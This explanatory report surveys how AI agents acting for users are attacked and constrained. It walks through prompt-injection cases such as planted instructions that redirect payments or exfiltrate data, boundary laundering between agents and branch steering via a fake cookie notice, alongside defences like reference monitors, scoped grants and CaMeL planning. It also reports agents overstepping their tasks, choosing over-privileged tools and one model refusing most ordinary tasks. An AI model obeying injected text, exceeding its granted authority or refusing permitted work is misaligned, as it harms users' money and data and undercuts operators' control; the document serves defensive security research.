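The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that shopping agents could buy things for people, relies on signed mandates. In one mode, the user leaves after approving an open mandate that sets limits on a purchase. The agent then chooses a specific offer and signs a closed mandate for it with its own key. The merchant and the payment services verify the signatures and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

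In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analyzed version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026. Even assuming that nobody can forge a signature, they listed 48 threats. They classed ten of these as semantic manipulation, in which the protocol accepts a mandate that differs in meaning from what the user intended. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they demonstrated attacks on a testbed they built.

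In one demonstration, a user asks for one camera at no more than 50 dollars. A sub-agent is supposed to compare each proposed mandate with the user's request and raise an alarm if they differ. But a software update has weakened the sub-agent's rule, so it now accepts differences that seem justified by the context. A dishonest merchant states in its catalog terms that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars, and that the recipient will be settled at checkout. The merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no recipient.

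The shopping agent turns this into an open mandate with a ceiling of 80 dollars and no restriction on who receives the money. The sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm. The user approves the higher ceiling, which is presented as spare room for checkout. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and the agent signs. The signatures are genuine, and the price is within the approved limit.

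The attack combines a false claim that the purchase needs extra authorization with a false 80-dollar ceiling. The agent stays within the user's rights, since the user is allowed to spend 80 dollars. The user even approves the mandate, relying on the merchant's explanation.

The chain also depends on the weakened rule, and Aviv and colleagues state that the chain fails if any link is missing. One remedy they propose is that the software that asks for the user's approval should show the exact ceiling and reject any amount above the user's limit. This would stop the overcharge because the user stated the 50-dollar limit at the start, so the software has something reliable to compare with the mandate. Dana's request in case B gives the software nothing comparable to check against.

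Another demonstration is closer to borrowed rights. Several merchants and the service that issues payment credentials share one layer of tools. A competitor of a camera store runs a tool server on that layer and gives its price tool nearly the same name as the official one. Some price requests reach the competitor by mistake and reveal the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor uses such an identifier to call tools reserved for the credential service. The service accepts the calls because they arrive over a legitimate merchant's channel, and it never checks whether the caller has the role these tools require.

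To stop these calls, Aviv and colleagues propose that every call carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction. The service could then refuse the competitor. The signature would not help the user who wanted a 50-dollar camera, because the user's own agent signed the purchase.

### Meta's support assistant

An incident at Meta in 2026 shows how much damage attackers can do by borrowing a deployed agent's rights. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that outsiders exploited an AI-assisted account recovery system for Instagram and that the company discovered the vulnerability on 31 May. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that attackers asked the support chatbot to send a verification code to their own email address, after which they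 could reset the password and take over the account. A notice that Meta filed in Maine dates the first attacks to about 17 April.

Meta notified 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that the number of victims may be lower, because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets Meta counted. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cited researchers who said that even accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had been hacked, but Meta later counted only accounts without it.

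The attackers had no right to reset these passwords, but the recovery system did. This resembles the salary example, except that the attackers posed as the account owners, so the incident was also partly forgery. Siu and colleagues' condition assumes an authenticated user, but someone locked out of an account cannot log in to prove who they are. A recovery service that acted only with the rights of authenticated users would refuse the rightful owners too, so it needs other evidence of ownership, such as access to the email address already on file.

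Meta's recovery system did not check this evidence properly. In the notice that Whittaker quotes, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code, which failed to verify that the supplied address matched the one on file. Whittaker instead describes hackers tricking the chatbot. Meta's is the only insider account, and the company has a reason to present the failure as an ordinary bug. Under either account, a working check outside the model that compared the two addresses would have stopped the reset link from going to a stranger, however the attacker phrased the request.

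Such a comparison needs an address that was on file before the attack and that the attacker cannot change in the same conversation. Engadget reported that the attackers appeared to ask the chatbot to change the account's email address before they requested a password reset. If the chatbot could make that change without proof of ownership, the attackers could make the two addresses match.

### Overstepping without an attacker

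Misdirection requires an attacker, but an agent can exceed its task without one. Siu and colleagues call this task drift. In their example, a cooking assistant sees that a recipe recommends a certain pan and adds one to the shopping cart, although the user asked only for ingredients.

*Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a March 2026 report that an in-house AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people without authorization. This may be a real case of misdirection, but the brief account mentions no attacker, which suggests overstepping instead.

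A reference monitor blocks a forbidden action whether the agent oversteps on its own or an attacker misdirects it, but estimates of how often one happens do not apply to the other. An agent that oversteps once in ten thousand ordinary tasks may fail far more often against an attacker, who can choose the text it reads and try again after each failed attempt.

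## Narrowing what the agent is allowed to do

The read-only restriction that would have protected the invoice inbox applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of separate permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent receives its tasks as text, so software can work out its permissions for each one.

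Actual permissions are usually much wider. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Models do not reliably make up for this. In a test of eleven models cited by *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), they often picked tools with more permission than they needed, and did so more often after a failure. An instruction to follow least privilege helped only slightly once failures had accumulated. Telling the models how much privilege each tool carries worked better, but the model still made the choice, and an attacker may be steering it.

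### A permitted tool and an authorized call

Surapani and colleagues list several levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's authority: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the arguments of the call, the data returned, and the authority passed to sub-agents. Common agent software controls the first level and leaves much of the rest to the developer.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers tend to confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent can call. ("Capability" here means an available function, not an unforgeable token.) Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, may go ahead for this principal in this session. If Dana's assistant may use the payment tool, capability gating won't stop a payment to the fraudster. A format check won't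 either, because the fraudster's account number is as well formed as the supplier's.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three had capability gating, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy and refused calls that failed. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model has named, checks the shape of the input and runs the tool. Stripe's toolkit limits the types of action, and the company's access keys can limit them further, but the toolkit forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi, who studied a partly overlapping set of frameworks, say these findings agree with theirs.

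To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a simulated payment system and gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. ScopeGate, a checkpoint that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call. It first checks that the policy covers the tool, then that each restricted argument is on a list of allowed values, and then that any amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling. It also requires a one-time key for actions that would do harm if repeated. ScopeGate refuses the call if any check fails or a software error occurs.

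None of 48 prepared attempts to evade ScopeGate succeeded, nor did any of 29 attempts by a model that received the reason for each refusal. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not reject it. In another test, two inexpensive models read a plausible message about updated finance details, much like the invoice in case B. Both tried to redirect the payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused because the new account was not on its list.

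As with the rules in Kodathala's gateway, the model must not be able to change this list. Otherwise, Mellafe Zuvic notes, the injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a comparable product for general use in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against policies that a company's security staff can write without changing the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The policies can depend on the arguments of a call, such as the amount of a refund.

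### The grant and the check

A per-call check needs a record of what the caller may do. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define such a record for systems in which one agent hands work to another. They call it a grant:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

The holder *h* is the agent that may use the grant, and *p* is the purpose. *L* is a set of data labels, such as "confidential contract clause". *O* is the set of permitted operations, and *S* is the set of sinks, the places to which the agent may send data. *d* is the maximum number of further levels of delegation, and *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant. A capability in DelegateGuard is an unforgeable identifier that points to a grant and, if another agent delegated the capability, to the one it came from.

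A reference monitor outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant. In the main example, a user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides up work, to summarize a confidential contract, and the orchestrator assigns the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web endpoint before formatting. Suppose the worker proposes two transmissions and gives the same purpose for both. One returns the formatted summary to the user, and the other sends the covenants to the outside endpoint.

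| The monitor requires | Worker's grant | Summary to the user | Covenants to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor is the holder | the worker | pass | pass |
| The purpose falls within the grant's purpose | formatting a contract summary | pass | pass |
| The grant includes the operation | transform, transmit | pass | pass |
| The grant includes every label on the data | confidential contract | pass | pass |
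| The grant includes the sink | reply to the user | pass | **fail** |
| No grant in the chain is revoked | all active | pass | pass |

The monitor refuses if even one condition fails, and it does so without recognizing the clause as malicious. The third and fourth rows show why permission to transmit confidential data is not enough by itself to let the worker send that data anywhere.

### Attenuation and revocation

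The worker might try to get around its grant by creating a helper with a broader one. DelegateGuard prevents this with attenuation, the rule that an agent can pass on authority only in equal or narrower form. A parent grant can produce a child grant, marked here with a prime, only if

$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d$$

where the first condition means that the child's purpose equals the parent's or is a part of it. In the contract example, the orchestrator may also read, delegate and send data to an internal destination. It can leave those rights out of the worker's grant, but it cannot add the outside endpoint, because its own grant does not include it.

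The rule holds at every step, so the sinks at the end of a chain are always a subset of those in the first grant. Agents therefore cannot send data to a sink outside that grant, however many of them an attacker has misled, provided that every action passes through the monitor, nobody can forge a capability or alter the monitor, and the monitor's code is correct. This guarantee does not depend on the models' judgement.

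Revocation removes authority that an agent already has. When a user cancels a task, the monitor marks the first capability and every capability derived from it as revoked. Agent systems often queue jobs, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled its task. The worker's own grant might look valid, but the monitor checks the whole chain of delegation and refuses the request.

DelegateGuard stores the chain in a central table, whereas macaroons, the tokens with chained tags described in the section on forgery, let an agent narrow its authority without contacting the service that issued the token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an online forum with access to a range of stored files. The forum can add restrictions to its token so that a visitor can use only one file, for a limited time and from one network address. All restrictions must hold at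 once, so a looser one added later has no effect. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the user's access.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to chains of agents. Each agent must list the permissions it passes on, and the final permissions are those that appear on every list. If an agent omits its list, the system refuses the request instead of passing on all of that agent's permissions. In the researchers' measurements, delegation was about 30 times as fast as with standard token exchange, which has to contact the central service for each narrower token. CAPMAS still contacts that service before every final action. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP has no way to narrow authority at each step between agents.

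### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation: sending data to an outside sink, delegating more authority than the agent has, and acting after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers point out that the test's design guarantees this result, because each attack breaks one of the monitor's rules and any correct implementation would block it. DelegateGuard also made no errors on 517,401 emails from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a company's mail, but it checks only labels and sinks, so the text of the emails could not affect its decisions.

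The need for such a monitor depends on how often models propose these actions. Two small open models, with about 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, proposed them in 42 and 44 of the 45 attacks, respectively. In a longer test, agents based on the 7-billion-parameter model exchanged messages, learned when the monitor had refused an action, and could revise their plans. The monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9 of 45, and the agents completed every legitimate task with the monitor in place. In one case, the model proposed the same forbidden transmission again after the monitor refused it.

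All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, in which the agent posts comments to a public repository. In a smaller check, models of up to 72 billion parameters also leaked only through this workflow. Four of the five workflows use templates instead of real documents. The 0.20 depends largely on the proportion of public sinks in the benchmark, so a company whose agents mostly write to public places could expect a higher rate.

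The researchers then wrote 26 attacks for an adversary who knows the rules, most of which stay inside the agent's grant. Eighteen leaked data with no defence and three with DelegateGuard, again through the public comment. A plain list of allowed sinks also let three through. In a separate set of ten cases that such a list cannot distinguish from legitimate use, DelegateGuard blocked all ten and the list blocked none. In five of these, the user had already cancelled the task, and in the other five the agent sent the wrong data to an allowed sink.

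Blocking the wrong data requires accurate labels. In the intended design, the connector (the software that fetches data from a mailbox or repository) attaches the labels, and the agent cannot remove them. The adaptive test instead let the agent declare its own labels. An agent that declares none always passes the label check, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Tracking labels through everything a model reads and writes is a separate problem that other designs focus on.

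### A sink that is both authorized and observable

The leaks through the public comment illustrate a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as Proposition 1. If a monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores the content and length of the message, then secret content can pass with the monitor's permission through any sink that an active chain authorizes and an attacker can observe.

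The proof takes a few lines. Let *M* be the monitor's decision and *c* the chain of grants. Since the sink *s* is authorized, there is some harmless message *x*₀ that the monitor permits. Replace it with a message *x*₁ that contains the secret, and leave everything else the same. The monitor does not look at the message, so

$$M(h, p, o, L, s, c; x_1) = M(h, p, o, L, s, c; x_0) = \text{permit}$$

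The attacker can observe the sink and reads the secret there. The argument parallels the one about the bank's signature check, which must give the same answer for two identical orders. Here the messages differ, but only in ways the monitor doesn't examine.

The proposition's claim about "arbitrary" secret content is too strong if the labels are reliable, because the proof keeps the set of labels *L* fixed. If an agent tried to post a customer record in a code review, and the record kept its label, *L* would change and the monitor would block the post. With reliable labels, the result covers only secrets whose labels the grant already includes. Leaking those secrets is still serious in the code-review workflow, where the agent has to comment on an undisclosed vulnerability and therefore holds a grant for that information.

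#### Looking at the message

The proposition does not apply to a monitor that reads messages. The researchers tested one that blocked any message containing a secret marker they had planted in the data. It stopped every leak in the adaptive test, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate actions. In full workflows, the agents completed only 20% of their ordinary tasks. The monitor could not distinguish a leak from a proper disclosure, because a contract summary sent to the user contains the same confidential material as one sent to an attacker.

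A less crude monitor could block the marker only in public comments. It would then let the user's summary through, but it would still need a rule for which facts about a vulnerability a reviewer may publish. Recognizing a secret in real text is also harder than finding a planted marker, since an agent can paraphrase or encode the secret.

Limits on the amount of information an agent can send are easier to enforce. If an agent can choose only from *k* fixed messages, the content of each message reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. A code reviewer restricted to "approve" and "request changes" therefore reveals at most one bit per message, while a free comment of 500 characters can contain a password. If the monitor also limits the number of messages, the restriction bounds the total leak, but it removes the explanation that makes a code review useful.

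A company can also remove another of the proposition's conditions by making the agent's sinks internal. In a test of three more workflows with public sinks, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. None did when every legitimate sink was treated as internal. An agent could therefore write its comment to a private draft, with a separate, checked decision on whether to publish it. This is a form of declassification. The secret could then leave only through that decision, so the company's security would depend on the person or system that makes it.

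### Errors in writing the first grant

Every guarantee so far depends on the first grant, which in DelegateGuard is written by a component called the trusted adapter. The prototype uses a template for each workflow, and a deployed system would combine workflow rules with company policy and the user's confirmation. The adapter does not work out what the user wants from free text, and the monitor enforces the grant even if it is wrong.

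Tran-Truong and colleagues measured this by keeping the monitor the same and changing the adapter's output. With a minimal grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside endpoint "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the other 15 failed because they used revoked authority. When the adapter instead left out the right to transmit, all 45 legitimate actions failed. Unlike a missing permission, which soon draws complaints, an excess one can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

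Language models could write grants, but they make mistakes that a syntax check does not reveal. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were wrong. Some contained no rule that prohibited the action. When access depended on ownership, 60% of the policies left out that condition. A rule for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a rule for every nurse. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, found that models without task-specific training rarely write valid code in Cedar, AWS's policy language, but often have the logic right when they do. They trained models on 5,800 scenarios with policies that software can check formally. Such a check can establish that a policy matches a precise specification, which Dana's one-line request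 does not provide.

Veski and colleagues select from existing permissions instead of writing free-form policies. Their software compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions before the agents start, then grants the closest matches, up to a fixed number. Among more than 3,100 permissions, it found all those the task needed in about 91% of cases and removed 99.5% of the unnecessary ones. The available permissions can be too coarse. For a question about the average salary on a project, the personnel service has no matching function, so the agent gets the right to read individual records, including the chief executive's. The designers then rely on a language model to notice a request that does not fit the question. They call a perfectly minimal grant intractable, because no finite list of permissions can capture every distinction that people make in ordinary language.

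Asking users to write the rules shifts the problem to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people set standing rules for an assistant that could spend, send, delete and read private information. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent tries to act. Participants with standing rules also blocked less unrequested activity than a group that decided on each action separately. In a separate test, the software that sorts tools into these categories failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

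Even a short rule written by an expert can differ from its stated purpose. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the accompanying rule allows only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The error is harmless and easy to spot in a rule this short. AWS's security blog argues that this approach scales only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, which becomes harder to achieve as exceptions accumulate.

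### Checking where an argument came from

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check that DelegateGuard lacks, on where an argument's value came from. Its policy can mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as security-sensitive. The system then rejects a value that appears only in untrusted content, like an email, and accepts one that also appears in the user's request or in a field the company trusts. An attacker therefore cannot pass the check by choosing an inconspicuous account number.

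A call that passes receives a signed token for one action on one resource. In the banking example, the right to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. The agent must first have obtained the right to read the balance, and it must state an intent from a fixed list. The stated intent limits how the agent can use the token, but it isn't evidence of what the user wants, because the model supplies it. When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, and the number of calls and lifetime cannot increase. DelegateGuard can also narrow the sinks and data labels, but its prototype has no expiry time.

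Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the 949 attacked tasks of AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Kodathala also used. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points.

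GPT-5.4's zeros do not show that the policy closed these attacks, because some still succeeded against GPT-4o behind the same kind of gate. The researchers found that some of those attacks targeted the agent's written answer instead of a tool, some used arguments that the policy had not marked, and some put a false value into a marked argument through a field that the policy had not labeled as untrusted. The last two are errors in the grant. Apparently no attack succeeded through these gaps with GPT-5.4, but this reflects the model's behaviour in one run and could change with a different attack.

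The researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and fixed them before the tests. They compared AgentCap with Progent, in which the model generates policies for each task. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, agents completed 68.04% under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap, partly because Progent's generated policies allowed only values that the model had predicted. AgentCap also includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions and dangerous combinations before it is used. In a customer-service policy, it found two rules that together made it impossible to delete a customer. The program cannot detect whether the company has trusted the wrong source.

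### The changed account number

How much a narrow grant helps in case B depends on which arguments it restricts. If DelegateGuard treats the bank as a single sink, the account number is part of the message content, which the monitor does not check. The payment then goes through for the same reason as the leak in Proposition 1.

A payment limit checks the amount of a payment but not the account that receives it. A limit of 5,000 euros would let the fraudster receive the full 4,800 euros. A limit of 2,000 euros would stop the fraud, but it would also block the supplier's genuine invoice. The limit therefore only caps the loss from each order.

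A list of known accounts blocks payment of the altered invoice, as it blocked the redirected payouts in Mellafe Zuvic's tests. But ScopeGate checks each argument separately. If another approved supplier intercepted the invoice and put in its own account number, the order would pass because the account is on the list and the amount is below the ceiling. Catching this would require comparing the account number with the record of the supplier named on the invoice.

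AgentCap can make this comparison indirectly if the company marks the account as sensitive and trusts the account field in its supplier records. It would then reject a number that appeared only in the invoice. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a sensitive argument must either have an exact value fixed in advance or come from a specified field in a specified tool's result. A planner given only Dana's request and the tool descriptions could require that the account come from the supplier's record. The model would then not choose the account, and nothing in the invoice could change it.

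These checks also block legitimate payments. If the supplier really has changed banks, the new account is not on record, and the order fails until someone updates the record. Kodathala's list of known payees also blocked a legitimate first payment. If the company let the assistant update supplier records from incoming invoices, a fraudster could get a false account number into the record and wait for the next payment run. The records therefore need at least as much protection as the payments, including a way to authenticate changes to a supplier's account.

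## Keeping untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, but the model still decides how to use them after reading text from outsiders. In several designs, a model instead plans the actions before the agent reads any of that text, which then supplies values for the plan.

### Planning before reading

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed a design with two models in 2023 under the name "Dual LLM". CaMeL, a system from 2025, is a concrete version of it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

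- A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. It never receives the contents of an email, web page or file.
- A quarantined model reads that material when the program needs something from it, such as a summary or a date. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It records which earlier values each new value depends on, and it checks a security policy before every tool call.

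For Dana's request to pay this week's approved supplier invoices, the planning model might write this program:

```python
emails = search_mailbox("supplier invoices from this week")
for email in emails:
    invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, amount and account number.", email)
    if is_approved(invoice.supplier):
        submit_payment(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount, invoice.account)
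```

The planning model finishes before the interpreter runs the first line and refers to the emails and their contents only by variable name.

Suppose one invoice contains an instruction to forward Dana's mailbox to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can only return text for the three fields. The program has no line that forwards mail, and nothing in an invoice can add one. The attack therefore fails even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model.

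The attack succeeds in case B, the invoice with the changed account number. The quarantined model correctly reads the false number, and the program passes it to the bank. The planning model wrote every step for Dana.

The interpreter's records show that the account number came from an email, so a policy could reject it, as AgentCap can. The planning model could also build ToolFence's rule into the program, so that the account comes from the supplier's record:

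```python
        record = find_supplier(invoice.supplier)
        submit_payment(record.name, invoice.amount, record.account)
```

The false account number now has no effect, as long as the record is correct. But the invoice still determines which supplier the company pays and how much, and the number of emails determines how many payments the loop makes. If an approved supplier bills 6,800 euros for goods worth 4,800, the program pays 6,800.

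### What control-flow integrity guarantees

In conventional software security, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths that a predefined policy permits. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the term to agents, where the control flow is the selection and order of tool calls. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines the tool calls from the results that earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. In symbols,

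$$\pi = \mathrm{Plan}(u, e), \qquad a_{k+1} = \pi(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

where *u* is the user's instruction, *e* is the other trusted information, *r*₁ to *r_k* are the results so far, and *a*_{k+1} is the next tool call. An attacker may control some of the results but has no influence on the plan π. In an ordinary agent, by contrast, the model makes up the plan as it goes along, with the attacker's text in its context.

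The guarantee offers more protection when the plan has few branches that untrusted data can select. If a plan had a branch for every available tool and a word from an email selected the branch, it would satisfy the definition but leave the attacker almost as free as before.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper calls it branch steering, where an attacker uses false information to send the agent down a branch already in its plan. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used in earlier sections. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and the program compares the description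 with what the plan specifies.

The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a routine for closing cookie notices, so when the quarantined model located the fake one, the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model to verify the click reliably stopped the researchers' attacks. It is hard to write a rule about permitted actions, because a click at given coordinates could close a notice, delete a file or open a hostile page.

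Planning without seeing the screen also makes the agent fail many tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues tested the two-model design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With the design, it completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt. The abstract's figure of up to 57% of performance retained counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

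### Three protected agents that leak

The planning model is safe only if its instructions come from someone it should obey. When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent treats the sender as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show what can go wrong with three agents that each run CaMeL. An orchestrator passes work to a database agent, which can run queries, and a notification agent, which can send emails and Slack messages.

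The user asks for a summary of all job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the same details to an outside email address. The database agent runs its query and returns the result without any change to its plan. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarizes the result, and the planted instruction survives in the summary. The orchestrator's program then makes this call:

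```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The summary is now part of the notification agent's instructions. Its planning model treats the planted text as a request from its user and writes a program with two steps, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. The orchestrator and the database agent follow the same plans they would have without the attack. The notification agent also follows its plan, but that plan came from untrusted text.

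The researchers call this boundary laundering because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to the next. They ran the agents without any policy on data. A list of permitted recipients at the email tool would have stopped this message. A policy based on the data's origin might not have, because the notification agent received the text as its user's own words.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Much of their paper concerns threats not yet widely seen in practice, such as secret collusion between agents. Boundary laundering is simpler, because it only requires an honest agent to quote a document to another agent.

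#### Why the failure is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem isn't peculiar to these three agents. They consider agents arranged in a tree, in which a parent calls a child in the same way as it calls a tool. The proof rests on an expressivity assumption, which says that the agents are flexible enough to do two ordinary things:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
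2. For any two of an agent's tools, which may be the same tool twice, and any input *q* to the first, some instruction makes the agent call the first tool with *q* and then call the second with an input that depends on the first one's result. Child agents count as tools.

The claim is that a system lacks control-flow integrity if its tree has more than one agent and at least one tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

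To prove it, take an agent *A* that has the untrusted tool. Since the tree contains other agents, *A* has a child or a parent. If it has a child, by the second assumption some instruction makes *A* call the tool and use the result to write the child's instruction. If it has a parent, by the first assumption some instruction *q* makes *A* return the untrusted result to the parent. By the second assumption, the parent can send *q* to *A* and then call *A* again with an instruction based on the answer. In both cases, a planning model receives an instruction that depends on untrusted data.

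The proof shows that a harmful combination exists, but not that every task leads to one. Protecting each agent separately still prevents attacks that must take over the agent reading the hostile text. A different attack, which used untrusted public data to try to make a database agent open a private database, failed in all five trials when each agent ran CaMeL.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

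The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two parts. The child's planning model reads the message, while the data travels in named variables whose contents it never receives:

```python
notification_agent(
    "Send the attached summary to Julie via Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The interpreter enforces the separation by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output, and by passing each variable along with the record of its origin. The proof above no longer applies, because a parent can't turn a tool's output into an instruction, though it can still pass that output on.

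With the repair, the system has a single overall plan, which is the orchestrator's program with each call to a child replaced by that child's program, at every level. All of these programs follow from the user's request and other trusted information. Branch steering remains possible. If the orchestrator's program sends one message when a database query finds something and another when it finds nothing, whoever controls the database chooses which message is sent.

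The argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but CaMeL's doesn't. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that it can miss an influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a program sets `urgent = False` and changes it to `True` if an email contains the word "urgent". When the email lacks the word, the line that changes the value never runs, so the interpreter can leave `urgent` marked as trusted, although the email determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents arranged in a tree, not agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

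### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each of three set-ups. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of 97 ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

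| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, individual | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, individual | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

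The attacks came from a fixed set that GPT-5.5 resisted even without protection. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The argument about plans is a stronger reason to trust the repair because it doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes.

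GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 percentage points, a loss of nearly a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do, though the researchers call the loss modest for the strongest models. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, with 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, from 88.4% to 67.9% for Fable 5, and from 64.3% to 26.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

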